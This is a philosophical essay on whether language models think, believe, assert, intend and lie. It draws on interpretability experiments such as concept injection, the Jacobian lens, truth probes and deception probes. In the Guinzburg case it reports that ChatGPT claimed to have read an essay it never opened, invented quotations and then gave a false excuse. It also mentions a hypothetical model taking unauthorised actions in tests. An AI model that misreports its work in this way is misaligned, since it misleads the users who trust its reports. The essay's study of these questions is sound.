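A report is better evidence of an inner state if researchers know independently what the state is. Later in 2025, Lindsey put concepts into Claude models and asked whether they noticed. He found the difference between a model's vectors for, say, text in capital letters and the same text in lower case. He then added this difference to the model's vectors while it answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought. In a successful trial, the model replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

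The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, so it wasn't just guessing. In the successful trials, it reported an injected thought before writing anything about the concept, so it can't have inferred the thought by reading its own reply.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on expression, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", in a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually apologised and called the word an accident. But if he also inserted the concept of bread into its activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it.

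The text was the same in both cases, so the model wasn't relying on it alone. It also drew to some extent on whether its earlier states had fitted the word. A system that can do this has some way to distinguish a word that came from its own states from one that somebody else put there. The reason it invented for "bread" is still false, like the shopper's story about the knit.

The ability was unreliable, with an 80 per cent failure rate. Planted concepts are also unnatural, so a model that detects a strange disturbance in its activations might not detect an ordinary belief.

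### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model could report if the occasion arose. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that a small part of what the brain processes becomes available to many other processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example that people have access to a deliberate plan about where to go shopping but not to the circuits that adjust their posture.

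Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a vector **h** at some layer ℓ and position *t* in the text. They calculate how a tiny change in it would change the vectors in the final layer, at that position and at later positions *t*′. They average the result over many positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

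Multiplying **h** by this matrix and then applying the network's last step gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such a vector tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt.

Each token has its own direction at each layer, and the researchers can swap one for another. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered. When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

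This result follows partly from the method, since the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words. So they obtained a fuller vector for each concept without using the lens, and split it into the part that the lens directions capture and the rest. The first part contained only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest. Most of what the network encodes about a sport seems to have little effect on which sport it names.

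Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the experiment with planted thoughts. When the start of the reply already contained the false claim that a thought had been planted, the model was most likely to name an elephant. But "elephant" also ranked high in the lens while the model was reading the question, so the model named a concept that was active in it, even though nobody had planted it. When the researchers planted "lightning", the model named lightning, and the word hadn't appeared earlier in the reply.

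### Concepts that the model reasons with

A state that only made the model more likely to produce the word "spider" would hardly be a thought about spiders. Gurnee and colleagues therefore gave models sentences to complete, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the lens, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Sonnet 4.5, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

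Across 50 such questions, the exchange produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers did, which suggests that the network used the animal to find the number, rather than that the direction for "ant" contains a little of "6".

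They also tested whether one exchange would change several answers together, as it should if the state has the content they attribute to it. They replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's each time. The exchange succeeded in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words, whose directions were only weakly active before the exchange. So the evidence is good for some concepts and poor for others.

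A training experiment gives further evidence that what a model would say is connected to what it does. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations that nobody interrupted, and removing the new concepts from its activations largely undid the improvement. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, liked the experiment but thought other theories could have predicted the same result.

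### Knowing that a passage is in Spanish

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French".

| Task | After the exchange |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo, not García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish, as before |
| Notice an inserted French sentence | Still notices it |

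The pattern held across eight passages. When the model answers "French", its answer matches one of its internal states, which also guides its choice of author. But other states still carry the information that the passage is in Spanish, and these guide the model's writing, so there is no single inner fact for "This passage is in French" to match.

People's reports can also differ from the information that guides their actions. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, mention visual illusions that affect what people see and report but don't always affect their hand movements (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, invited by Anthropic). Someone who misjudges a disc's size but reaches for it with the right grip sincerely expresses what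 she thinks, although something in her has the size right. By that standard, "French" could express the model's thought even while its writing relies on better information.

In a third case, the relevant information appears in the lens only when a question requires it. A model that continues a text with short lines must track the length of each line. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties didn't affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

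This may help explain Claude's false story about addition. Dehaene and Naccache write that people's introspection works mainly for slow, step-by-step calculations, and they suspect that Claude has a similar limit. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens at successively later layers. If Dehaene and Naccache are right, a model should describe these steps more accurately than the two parallel calculations behind 36 plus 59. Researchers could test this by comparing its descriptions of both.

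The lens also gives some evidence about written reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. This harmed Sonnet 4.5's answers to school mathematics problems much less when it could write out its steps than when it could not. They infer that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in its activations. If so, the model uses the written steps to reach its answer in such cases, even if they leave out some of its reasoning.

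### Thoughts that stay out of the reply

A model's reply may also leave out something that the lens picks up. When Claude read fabricated search results, words like "fake" and "fraud" appeared in the lens, though its reply didn't necessarily mention any suspicion. When researchers wrote the start of Claude's reply in a way that went against its preferences, "BUT" appeared in the lens, and Claude continued the reply without objecting. One might describe these words as thoughts that the model did not express.

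But an active concept is less than a thought. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting, and "orange" appeared at the top of the lens's output. When they told models to ignore a concept, it still sometimes became active, though less often. A person who tries not to think of a white bear has the same trouble. Having a concept active doesn't mean that the person or the model believes anything about bears or oranges. Similarly, "fake" could be part of a judgement that the results are fake, a judgement that they aren't, or a question about whether they are.

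Models' descriptions of their own experience are even harder to interpret. When the researchers removed the most active lens directions while a model described its stream of consciousness, its language became mechanical and detached. Control changes of the same size had little effect, so these descriptions depend on something in the network that the lens picks up. But the language changed in the same way when the model described somebody else opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The experiment therefore shows what the model needs to write about experience in general, and gives no evidence that it was describing an experience of its own.

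### How far others confirm it

Anthropic studied its own models, so it matters whether other researchers find the same things in other models. Nanda reports that he and two junior researchers replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Exchanging concepts changed the model's verbal reports, but only weakly. Their results on several languages agreed with Anthropic's. Their experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thinks this may be because they made mistakes or because the model was weaker.

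The most interesting disagreement was over questions with a hidden step. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model could first identify France and then look up its capital. Or it could take a shortcut, combining a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city to reach Paris without first identifying France. If it takes the shortcut, swapping "Paris" should work about as well as swapping "France". Swapping "Paris" worked better in Qwen, but swapping the country worked better at the relevant layers in Anthropic's models, so Nanda thinks the shortcut is unlikely in those models. He suspects that his questions were too easy to require two steps.

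Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept that some representations are specially available for reasoning and report, but doubt that the evidence establishes a single workspace. The concepts might influence the rest of the network in many unrelated ways, and the lens would still find them together because it selects whatever affects future words. This doubt matters less for the question of expression, because "spider" can cause the answer "8" through its content even if it shares no machinery with "soccer".

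A more serious limit is that the lens has directions only for single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it approximates the model's concepts incompletely. It also returns a list of words, which could be identical for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" even though these are different thoughts.

### What would count as a belief

In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for calling an inner state belief-like. Millière and Buckner summarise them:

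- *Accuracy*: the state tracks the truth.
- *Coherence*: it is consistent with the model's other such states. If the model represents "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as true, it should represent the negation as false.
- *Uniformity*: one method of reading the state works for every subject, so researchers don't need one method for capitals and another for chemistry.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state in producing its output.

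Accuracy has to apply to the whole collection of states, as Davidson's principle of charity does, because if every belief had to be true, nobody could have a false one. Uniformity seems the least obvious of the four, since a brain might store beliefs about faces and about arithmetic differently. But without it, a researcher could choose a new method for each subject and find "beliefs" in almost anything.

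The usual way to look for such states is to train a probe on a model's vectors for true and false statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that probes trained on plain statements did worse than chance on their negations. This is worse than it would be if the probes had learned nothing. They had learned something that usually goes with truth and that negation doesn't reverse. Suppose a probe had learned only whether a city and a country often occur together as capital and country:

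| Statement | Correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid is the capital of Spain | true | true |
| Barcelona is the capital of Spain | false | false |
| Madrid is not the capital of Spain | false | true |
| Barcelona is not the capital of Spain | true | false |

It would get every plain statement right and every negation wrong.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler soon found a way round this problem. They studied several open models and found that the vectors for true and false statements differ along two directions. Write τ = 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* = 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Then, roughly,

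$$\mathbf{h} \approx \boldsymbol{\mu} + \tau\,\mathbf{t}_G + \tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

where **μ** depends on the topic. The direction **t**_G separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while **t**_P reverses under negation. A probe trained only on plain statements can't tell the two apart and learns their sum. If they are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 2, it gives a plain statement the score 5τ and a negated one −3τ, so it gets the negations backwards. A probe trained on both kinds can pick out **t**_G. With this method they distinguished true from false statements with 94 per cent accuracy.

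In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, trained probes to detect deceptive replies by Llama 3.3 70B. When set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies, the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive ones in their tests. The researchers didn't consider this reliable enough to be a robust defence.

The failure on negations therefore came from particular probes and didn't show that models lack a general representation of truth. The later results make such a representation more plausible, at least for simple statements. But a probe could instead be responding to whether most people would call a statement true. Testing it on "Madrid is the capital of Spain" wouldn't reveal this, because the statement is true and most people would call it true. High accuracy also meets only the first of the four conditions. To test the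 fourth, researchers have to change the state and see whether the model's answers change.

### The probability of a word and confidence in a claim

Beliefs come in degrees, but Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argued in 2025 that the probabilities a language model computes for tokens don't measure its confidence in what those tokens mean. In the invented figures for the question about Spain, the token "Madrid" had a probability of 0.80. But if nearly all replies that begin with "The" or "It" also name Madrid, the probability that the model says Madrid is the capital is about 0.98.

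One could therefore add up the probabilities of all the sentences *s* that say that *p*:

$$P(\text{says that } p) = \sum_{s \text{ says that } p} P(s)$$

This removes the problem of wording, although somebody has to decide which sentences say that *p*. The result is still the probability that the model will say something, which needn't be its confidence that the statement is true. If a user asks for a story in which a confused tourist names the capital of Spain, the model may give "Barcelona" a probability of 0.9 without being at all confident that Barcelona is the capital.

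Millière and Buckner report that Keeling and Street also reject two other ways of measuring a model's confidence. Researchers could ask the model how confident it is, but it generates the reply partly at random, so it might give 90 per cent now and 70 per cent a moment later. They could also ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, but the count depends on the temperature setting, which the user can change without changing anything in the network. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and the only other answer 0.2, researchers will get the first about 94 times at temperature 0.5, 80 times at temperature 1 and 67 times at temperature 2.

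These objections are convincing reasons not to read a network's confidence directly off its output, but they don't show that a network has no degrees of confidence. It might contain a state that makes it check a source, hedge or refuse a bet when its evidence is poor. Such a state would be a much better candidate for a degree of confidence than the probability of a token.

### From active concepts to whole thoughts

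Chalmers wants researchers to look for whole propositional attitudes, such as believing that a war has started or wanting to start one. A list of active concepts would include "war" in both cases, which would not distinguish the belief from the desire. He calls this research *propositional interpretability*. Its main aim is "thought logging", which means recording a system's attitudes as they change.

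The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* gives an example from chess. The log first records the goal of winning the game, then a judgement, with a confidence of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. Such a log would separate what the system judges to be true from what it is trying to achieve, which the lens can't do.

No log of a system's attitudes could be complete, since there might be infinitely many. For example, anyone who believes that Madrid has more than a million inhabitants also believes that it has more than 999,999. Chalmers suggests starting with the attitudes active at a given moment. This suits the available methods, which mostly read activations. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish these activations from the lasting knowledge a model stores in its weights.

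The Decoder describes three existing methods and their limits. Some probes can detect that the concepts "Greg" and "Italy" are linked in the claim that Greg lives in Italy, but researchers find it hard to extend these probes to other claims. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features. One applied to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 found over 34 million, but features mostly represent concepts rather than claims. Researchers used causal tracing to find where a model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then changed the location to Rome. This comes closest to altering a belief, but it works for only one fact at a time and depends heavily on the prompt.

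### An experiment on the Madrid reply

These methods could be combined in an experiment on the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The researchers would first need a probe for the claim itself, one that gives the right result for its negation, its Spanish translation, and sentences that refer to the city without naming it. They would then alter the model's internal state so that it represented Barcelona as the capital, without changing anything else about the two cities. Replacing the whole representation of Madrid with that of Barcelona would not work, because it would also change other facts, such as which city the Prado is in.

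| What the researchers do | What should happen if the reply expresses the state |
|---|---|
| Alter the state and ask, in several languages, for the capital and the parliament | Every answer names Barcelona |
| Ask where the Prado is | It still answers "Madrid" |
| Undo the change | The old answers return |
| Ask for a story about a confused tourist | The tourist can name Barcelona while the state still represents Madrid |
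| Ask the model to copy out the sentence about Madrid, with the state altered | It copies the sentence correctly |

The first three rows test whether the state causes the answer because of its content. The last two test whether the words can vary independently of the state when they should. If altering the state also disrupted the copying, the state would help produce the word "Madrid" without representing Madrid as the capital.

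Gurnee and colleagues came close to the experiment in the first row when they exchanged the concepts "France" and "China". But this experiment has to change a single claim about a concept, which is where current methods are weakest. Traces of the old fact might also remain elsewhere in the network, as the Spanish passage left traces that kept the model writing in Spanish, so a mixed result would be hard to interpret.

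A model could pass every part of this experiment and still give a false account of how it knew the capitals of Europe. If asked, it might reply that it had learned them at school.

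## Who is speaking, and what it takes to attribute an intention

If a chatbot says "I learned it at school," the statement is false whatever "I" might refer to. "I read your essay" is harder to judge. Suppose, to simplify what happened to Amanda Guinzburg, that a user pastes in a link to her essay and the chatbot replies "I read your essay" without ever opening it. Most people would call the reply false, and some would call it a lie. But whether it is false depends on what "I" refers to, and it can be a lie only if whoever said it believed something else.

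### Candidates for "I"

One candidate for the speaker is the trained network, the set of weights that a company produces once and then uses for many conversations. If the essay was on the web, it may have been in the training data. The network would then have processed all of it months earlier, and "I read your essay" would be almost true. But the user would rightly feel cheated by this defence, because she wanted a judgement on a text she had just handed over.

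In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) distinguishes the bare model from the larger system that developers build around it. On his account, someone who gives the bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is asking which words are likely to come next in text that people write. He adds that knowing what comes next isn't the same as knowing a fact. "Little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody can know *that twinkle twinkle little*. This example shows that prediction needn't involve a fact, but it doesn't show that a network that predicts "Neil Armstrong" represents no fact about him. Shanahan's distinction is still useful, because the same weights may produce "I read your essay" in one conversation and "I can't open links" in another, and neither user would think her chatbot had contradicted itself.

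An abstract model can't cause anything by itself, so Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, assumes that the agent is a physical copy running on a server. But a physical copy doesn't match a conversation well, because a company can move the conversation from one machine to another between messages. If the first machine had opened the link and the second produced the reply, "I read your essay" would be false on this view, although the user would have no reason to complain. Frankish allows that there may be a case for a more fine-grained agent, such as the short-lived activity of one chat session.

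Perhaps "I" refers to a character instead. Shanahan describes how developers could get a bare model to converse by placing a hidden introduction before the user's question. The introduction announces a dialogue between a human and "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", and the model continues the script. In the essay case, the character is a conscientious editor, who has read the essay in the same sense that Sherlock Holmes has read the morning paper. The sentence is therefore true only within the story.

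In a later paper, Shanahan discusses systems that play a distribution of characters at once. If the user asks for another version of the reply, the software may sample one in which a franker assistant admits that the link didn't open. The character view explains this variation better than any other view, but its weakness is that the user wasn't asking about a story.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but that users treat them as props in a game of make-believe, in which they do have meaning. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, compare this to children using a cardboard box as a fire engine, and object that the account leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. The account also fits Guinzburg's case poorly, because she asked whether ChatGPT was *actually* reading her essays, and people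 ask that kind of question to end any make-believe.

Chalmers rejects both the abstract model and the hardware as the speaker. He thinks people talk to a thread, his term for a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts his comparison of a thread to an Amazon shopping cart. Machines around the world maintain the cart between them, but nobody concludes that it isn't real, or that it is fictional in the way Frodo is. On this view, "I read your essay" is false because nothing in this conversation opened the link, the same reason the user would give. The view also fits how chatbots work, since the interface sends the conversation so far, up to some limit, back to the network with every new message.

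Threads have odd features, though. If the company replaces the network overnight and the user carries on, the new network inherits a record of claims it had no part in producing. If she copies the conversation and continues it in two windows, each continuation can say "as I told you earlier" with equal justification. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on such mechanics and gives no account that includes experience. This objection is serious if only a subject of experience can speak. But we need the mechanics to find out which record the claim about the essay has to match.

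### Speaking for somebody else

The remaining candidates are people. In 2013 Philip Nickel proposed that machines speak on behalf of others. He compared them to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to the shop for a bag of flour. When she asks for the flour, she is making her father's request. Nickel held that ultimate responsibility for a machine's speech lies with persons or companies, or with nobody.

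In 2022 Green and Michel described a clearer case, a system that issues traffic fines for a police department. The department implicitly endorses whatever the system issues, so a speeding notice is the department's claim that the driver was speeding. Williams and Bayne reply that this works only where somebody has given a blanket endorsement. Companies that offer general-purpose chatbots do nearly the opposite, usually warning users that replies may be wrong.

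The word "I" is also a problem for the idea that a chatbot speaks for its company. When a lawyer reads out a client's statement, the "I" in "I regret what happened" refers to the client. If the chatbot speaks for the company in the same way, "I read your essay" means that the company read it, which nobody there believes or wanted to tell the user, so we still have to find who made the claim. Williams and Bayne report that Butlin and Viebahn contrast this kind of proxy with a spokesperson who has some freedom to decide what to say. But a spokesperson makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks and needs the abilities that assertion requires, so treating the chatbot as one assumes that it can already make assertions.

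The proxy account works much better when the chatbot speaks for the user. If she asks it to draft a letter to a literary agent containing the sentence "I have read your guidelines", she asserts that she has read them when she sends the letter, and nobody has asserted it before then.

Even where a company is clearly responsible for what its chatbot produces, that responsibility may not replace the commitments a speaker would have. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the commitments people take on in speech hold between particular speakers. If a friend says she has read your essay, she owes *you* an answer when you ask what she made of the ending. A company could refund a chatbot user's subscription, but that wouldn't meet this kind of obligation. It therefore seems best to treat who said something and who must answer for it as separate questions. The thread, together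 with whatever network is running it, has the best claim to be the speaker, if there is one, though the company may still be liable for any harm.

### Expressing a belief and taking on a commitment

A speaker can produce a meaningful sentence without asserting it. In Williams and Bayne's example, someone says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to practise the pronunciation or test a microphone. People make a similar distinction with chatbots. They complain about a "hallucination" when a false sentence answers a factual question, but not when it appears in a story they asked for.

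On one account, to assert something is to express a belief. Early versions required the speaker to have the belief, so a lie could not be an assertion. Later versions require only that the speaker be capable of believing or disbelieving what she says. The philosopher Bernard Williams tied assertion to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". On this account, "I read your essay" is an assertion only if the speaker is the sort of thing that can believe or disbelieve it.

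On the other account, to assert something is to commit oneself to it. Someone who asserts that she has read an essay is expected to defend the claim against reasonable challenges, explain how she knows, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and take it back if it turns out to be wrong. Williams and Bayne think that advanced chatbots do all this to an impressive degree.

In its conversation with Guinzburg, ChatGPT defended, explained and retracted a claim, as a committed speaker should, but this behaviour was worth little because each step introduced a new falsehood. When she challenged the claim, ChatGPT repeated it and supported it with quotations. When she replied that the lines weren't hers, it withdrew the claim and explained that it could usually read posts on Medium but had failed to retrieve an essay on Substack. According to Stone and Stojnić, it hadn't read the Medium posts either.

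Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, think that behaviour of this kind isn't enough. They require that the system's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that the agents it deals with be able to sanction it. They think a network with only pretraining fails the first requirement, while one that developers have fine-tuned for correctness may meet it but still fails the second.

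Williams and Bayne explain that a sanction, in this sense, has three conditions:

1. Others keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and training on human ratings arguably makes a chatbot sensitive to their judgements. Butlin and Viebahn deny that chatbots meet the third condition. They illustrate the need for it with a thermometer that has a complaint button and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer meets the first two conditions, but nobody would say that it asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss of credibility to be bad for it.

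Williams and Bayne answer with the example of a toddler. Her father asks what she did today, and she says "zoo!" She may only half understand the word, has a shaky grasp of what other people know, and doesn't worry about her reputation. They add that losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. Butlin and Viebahn's third condition would then exclude her as well as the chatbot. Williams and Bayne prefer to call her a "proto-asserter", who has some features of a full asserter and others only in part. They put chatbots in the same broad category, though with a different mix of features.

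Green and Michel doubted that a speech act can be partial, since someone either has promised or hasn't. That seems right about single acts, but a capacity can still come in degrees. A learner may be partly able to drive, even though each time she sets off she either stalls the car or doesn't. The harder problem for Williams and Bayne is the thermometer, which also has a couple of the features. They can reply that it doesn't explain or defend its readings and has nothing like a belief. But the more the difference depends on belief-like states, the less the commitment account explains.

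The toddler example makes it doubtful that something must be able to suffer from a bad reputation before it can assert. But Butlin and Viebahn are right that a chatbot's user loses one reason to trust what is said. A friend's claim to have read an essay is worth something partly because she would be embarrassed to be caught out, and nothing similar backs the chatbot's claim.

### Respect for the hearer

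Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues on moral grounds for the stronger conclusion that chatbots can't assert. When assertion works as it should, the speaker has *discursive respect* for the hearer, meaning she is disposed to give proper weight to what the hearer wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. In a joint undertaking, respect must be returned, or one side is freeloading. So if chatbots had discursive respect for us, we would owe it to them. Almotahari holds that we don't owe it to them, so they must lack it and can't be the cooperative speakers that assertion requires.

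A common reply to this argument is that an airport announcement gives passengers the same information whether an employee or a computer makes it, so one might call the computer's version a "quasi-assertion" and say that the difference in name doesn't matter. Almotahari answers that if quasi-assertion doesn't depend on respect, it passes on knowledge differently from ordinary assertion, perhaps as a reliable clock does.

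That answer is fair, but the main argument goes from what we owe chatbots to a conclusion about what they are like. The chatbot that switched from the Prado to the Reina Sofía when the user said she liked modern art seemed to give her purpose some weight. Someone impressed by this could accept Almotahari's premise about reciprocity and conclude that we do owe chatbots a little consideration. Blocking that conclusion would require evidence that the chatbot wasn't really deliberating about her purpose, which the moral premise can't provide.

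### Whether a chatbot acts for reasons

In the ordinary sense, people act for a reason when they do something because they want a result and believe that the action will bring it about. Frankish asks whether chatbots do this, and deliberately uses the standard most favourable to them, Dennett's intentional stance. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to visit the town where her favourite author was married, and it again answered Berdychiv. Frankish argues that one could have predicted such answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married there, and that attributing millions of other beliefs to it would be equally useful.

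Frankish finds no comparable reason to attribute many desires. People inform and warn one another because they have needs that they can't meet alone. A chatbot has no needs, so it would gain nothing by informing anyone. He compares it to a chess computer, which doesn't play for pleasure or to pass the time. The only desire we have to attribute to the computer is to play chess, and the only one we have to attribute to a chatbot is to play what he calls the *chat game*. The player receives text and has to respond in ways that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear, unless the instructions change the rules, for example by asking for fiction. On this view, chatbots only make moves in the game and never assert, advise, warn or apologise.

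"I read your essay" is hard to explain as a move in that game, because it isn't truthful. A player who wanted to follow the rules would have said that the link hadn't opened. Frankish accepts that chatbots often break the rule about truth, but ChatGPT's falsehoods in Guinzburg's conversation followed a pattern. They flattered her or made it look as though ChatGPT had done what she asked. A desire to please her predicts them better than a desire to follow the rules does. Frankish could reply that pleasing the user is one of the real rules, since training rewarded it. But if the rules are whatever a chatbot does, a desire to follow them predicts nothing.

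He also explains why people deserve a richer interpretation than chatbots. What people say fits into a great deal that they do without words, and we have to attribute many desires to them to make sense of it all. This was a good reason to treat the chatbots in his paper differently, but it is weaker for a system that searches for trains, buys a ticket and reports that it has done so. His argument from needs is unaffected, because such a system still gains nothing from the trip.

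### Keeping to a plan

The traveller who stopped comparing routes once she had decided on the F train had an intention in Michael Bratman's sense, a commitment to a plan. Such a commitment also shapes later choices. Someone who intends to go to Madrid on Friday turns down a dinner in Seville that night without reconsidering the trip, and keeps to her plan unless something gives her a reason to rethink it. Stone and Stojnić doubted that a system trained to pick the highest-scoring text commits to anything in this way.

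By 2026 many systems carried out long tasks in many steps, using tools and keeping their own notes. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy within limits that people set. They chose the term to avoid presupposing intentions like ours. Suppose such an agent spends several hours arranging the trip to Madrid. It writes down a plan to travel on Friday and then looks for a hotel. If it considers only hotels that are free on Friday, the plan is narrowing its later choices, as Bratman requires. If it starts over whenever it finds a slightly cheaper train on another day, it is comparing options and hasn't committed to any.

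An agent can have a commitment that is recorded only in its notes, just as plenty of people would forget their own plans without a diary. A better test is to change "Friday" to "Saturday" in the notes after the agent has bought the ticket. If the agent books a hotel for Saturday without noticing the conflict, it is following the latest instruction. If it notices that the ticket is for Friday, and asks or corrects the notes, it is treating the parts of the plan as having to fit together.

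An agent that passed such tests across many tasks would do much of what Bratman takes intentions to do, and it would be hard to deny that it had intentions merely because training had optimised it. The intention to get someone to Madrid would most naturally belong to the thread, since the same network is working on other people's tasks at the same time, but it would still be an intention. For the agent to mean something by "Your hotel is booked", it would also need the aim of letting the user know. One sign of that aim would be that it told her again if the first message failed to arrive, but not if she had already seen the booking.

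### When a falsehood is a lie

On the usual definition, a liar asserts something she believes to be false, normally so that someone else will believe it. Calling "I read your essay" a lie therefore assumes that the chatbot believed it hadn't read the essay. We can't tell from the reply whether it did. The chatbot might have represented the link as unopened and produced the sentence to hide this. It might have mistakenly represented the essay as part of the conversation. Or it might not have represented whether it had read the essay at all, and produced a sentence that editors often write at this point.

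ChatGPT later admitted to Guinzburg that it "never saw" certain passages, but this doesn't help, since a system that gives users what they seem to want would have made the same admission in any of these cases. Looking inside the network would be more useful. Apollo Research has trained probes for deceptive replies, which are a step towards this, but one would have to find a state about *this* link and show that it helped cause the false reply.

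A lie also requires the same person or system to hold the belief and make the assertion. The actor who plays Iago lies to nobody, although Iago deceives Othello in every performance. If the network believes the link is unopened and a character says "I read your essay", the words conflict with the belief, but nobody has lied. Someone who thinks the chatbot lied has to attribute both the belief and the assertion to one thing, such as the thread together with the network that runs it. A company would be lying only if people there knew the claim was false and had arranged for users to hear it.

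Suppose a developer holds back a new model because it took unauthorised actions in internal tests. To call the model deceptive, and not only hard to control, we would need evidence that it internally represented what it had done and gave its testers a different account.

### From "the sentence says" to "it lied"

Freire and colleagues point out that the verb "says" in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" encourages readers to think of an intentional speaker. "The sentence says that *p*" doesn't, although it uses the same verb. The attributions below become more demanding from top to bottom, but a lower one doesn't always require those above it. An animal might believe something without being able to say it, and a liar says and means that *p* without believing it. Each cell gives what someone holding the position would need to find before making the attribution.

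| Attribution | Words need intentions | Words keep their public meaning | Thoughts are what best makes sense of behaviour | Thoughts are inner states with content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The sentence says that *p*" | An intention, perhaps implicit, to use the words with that content | Words and grammar with the right history | An interpretation of how the speaker or community uses the words | Content that comes from thoughts, possibly other people's |
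| "It said that *p*" | The same intention, in the system itself | In a thin sense, only that it produced the sentence; for assertion, something the view leaves open | That treating the output as telling someone something helps to explain what the system does | An inner state that leads it to put *p* forward, and does so because of the state's content |
| "It meant that *p*" | An intention to communicate that *p* | A communicative intention, which the meaning of the words doesn't supply | That an aim of getting *p* across predicts what it does when the hearer misunderstands | A state that represents the hearer's coming to believe that *p* as a goal, and guides the words |
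| "It believes that *p*" | A belief, which may be implicit and show only in what it does | Something beyond the words, which the view leaves open | That the belief is part of the best overall explanation of its behaviour | A state with the content that *p*, which it relies on in reasoning and action |
| "It lied" | An intention to communicate that *p*, with a belief that *p* is false | An assertion that *p* and a contrary belief, neither of which follows from the false sentence | That a contrary belief and an aim to mislead explain more than a mistake or a habit would | A state representing *p* as false, and an aim to mislead that produces the words, both belonging to the speaker |
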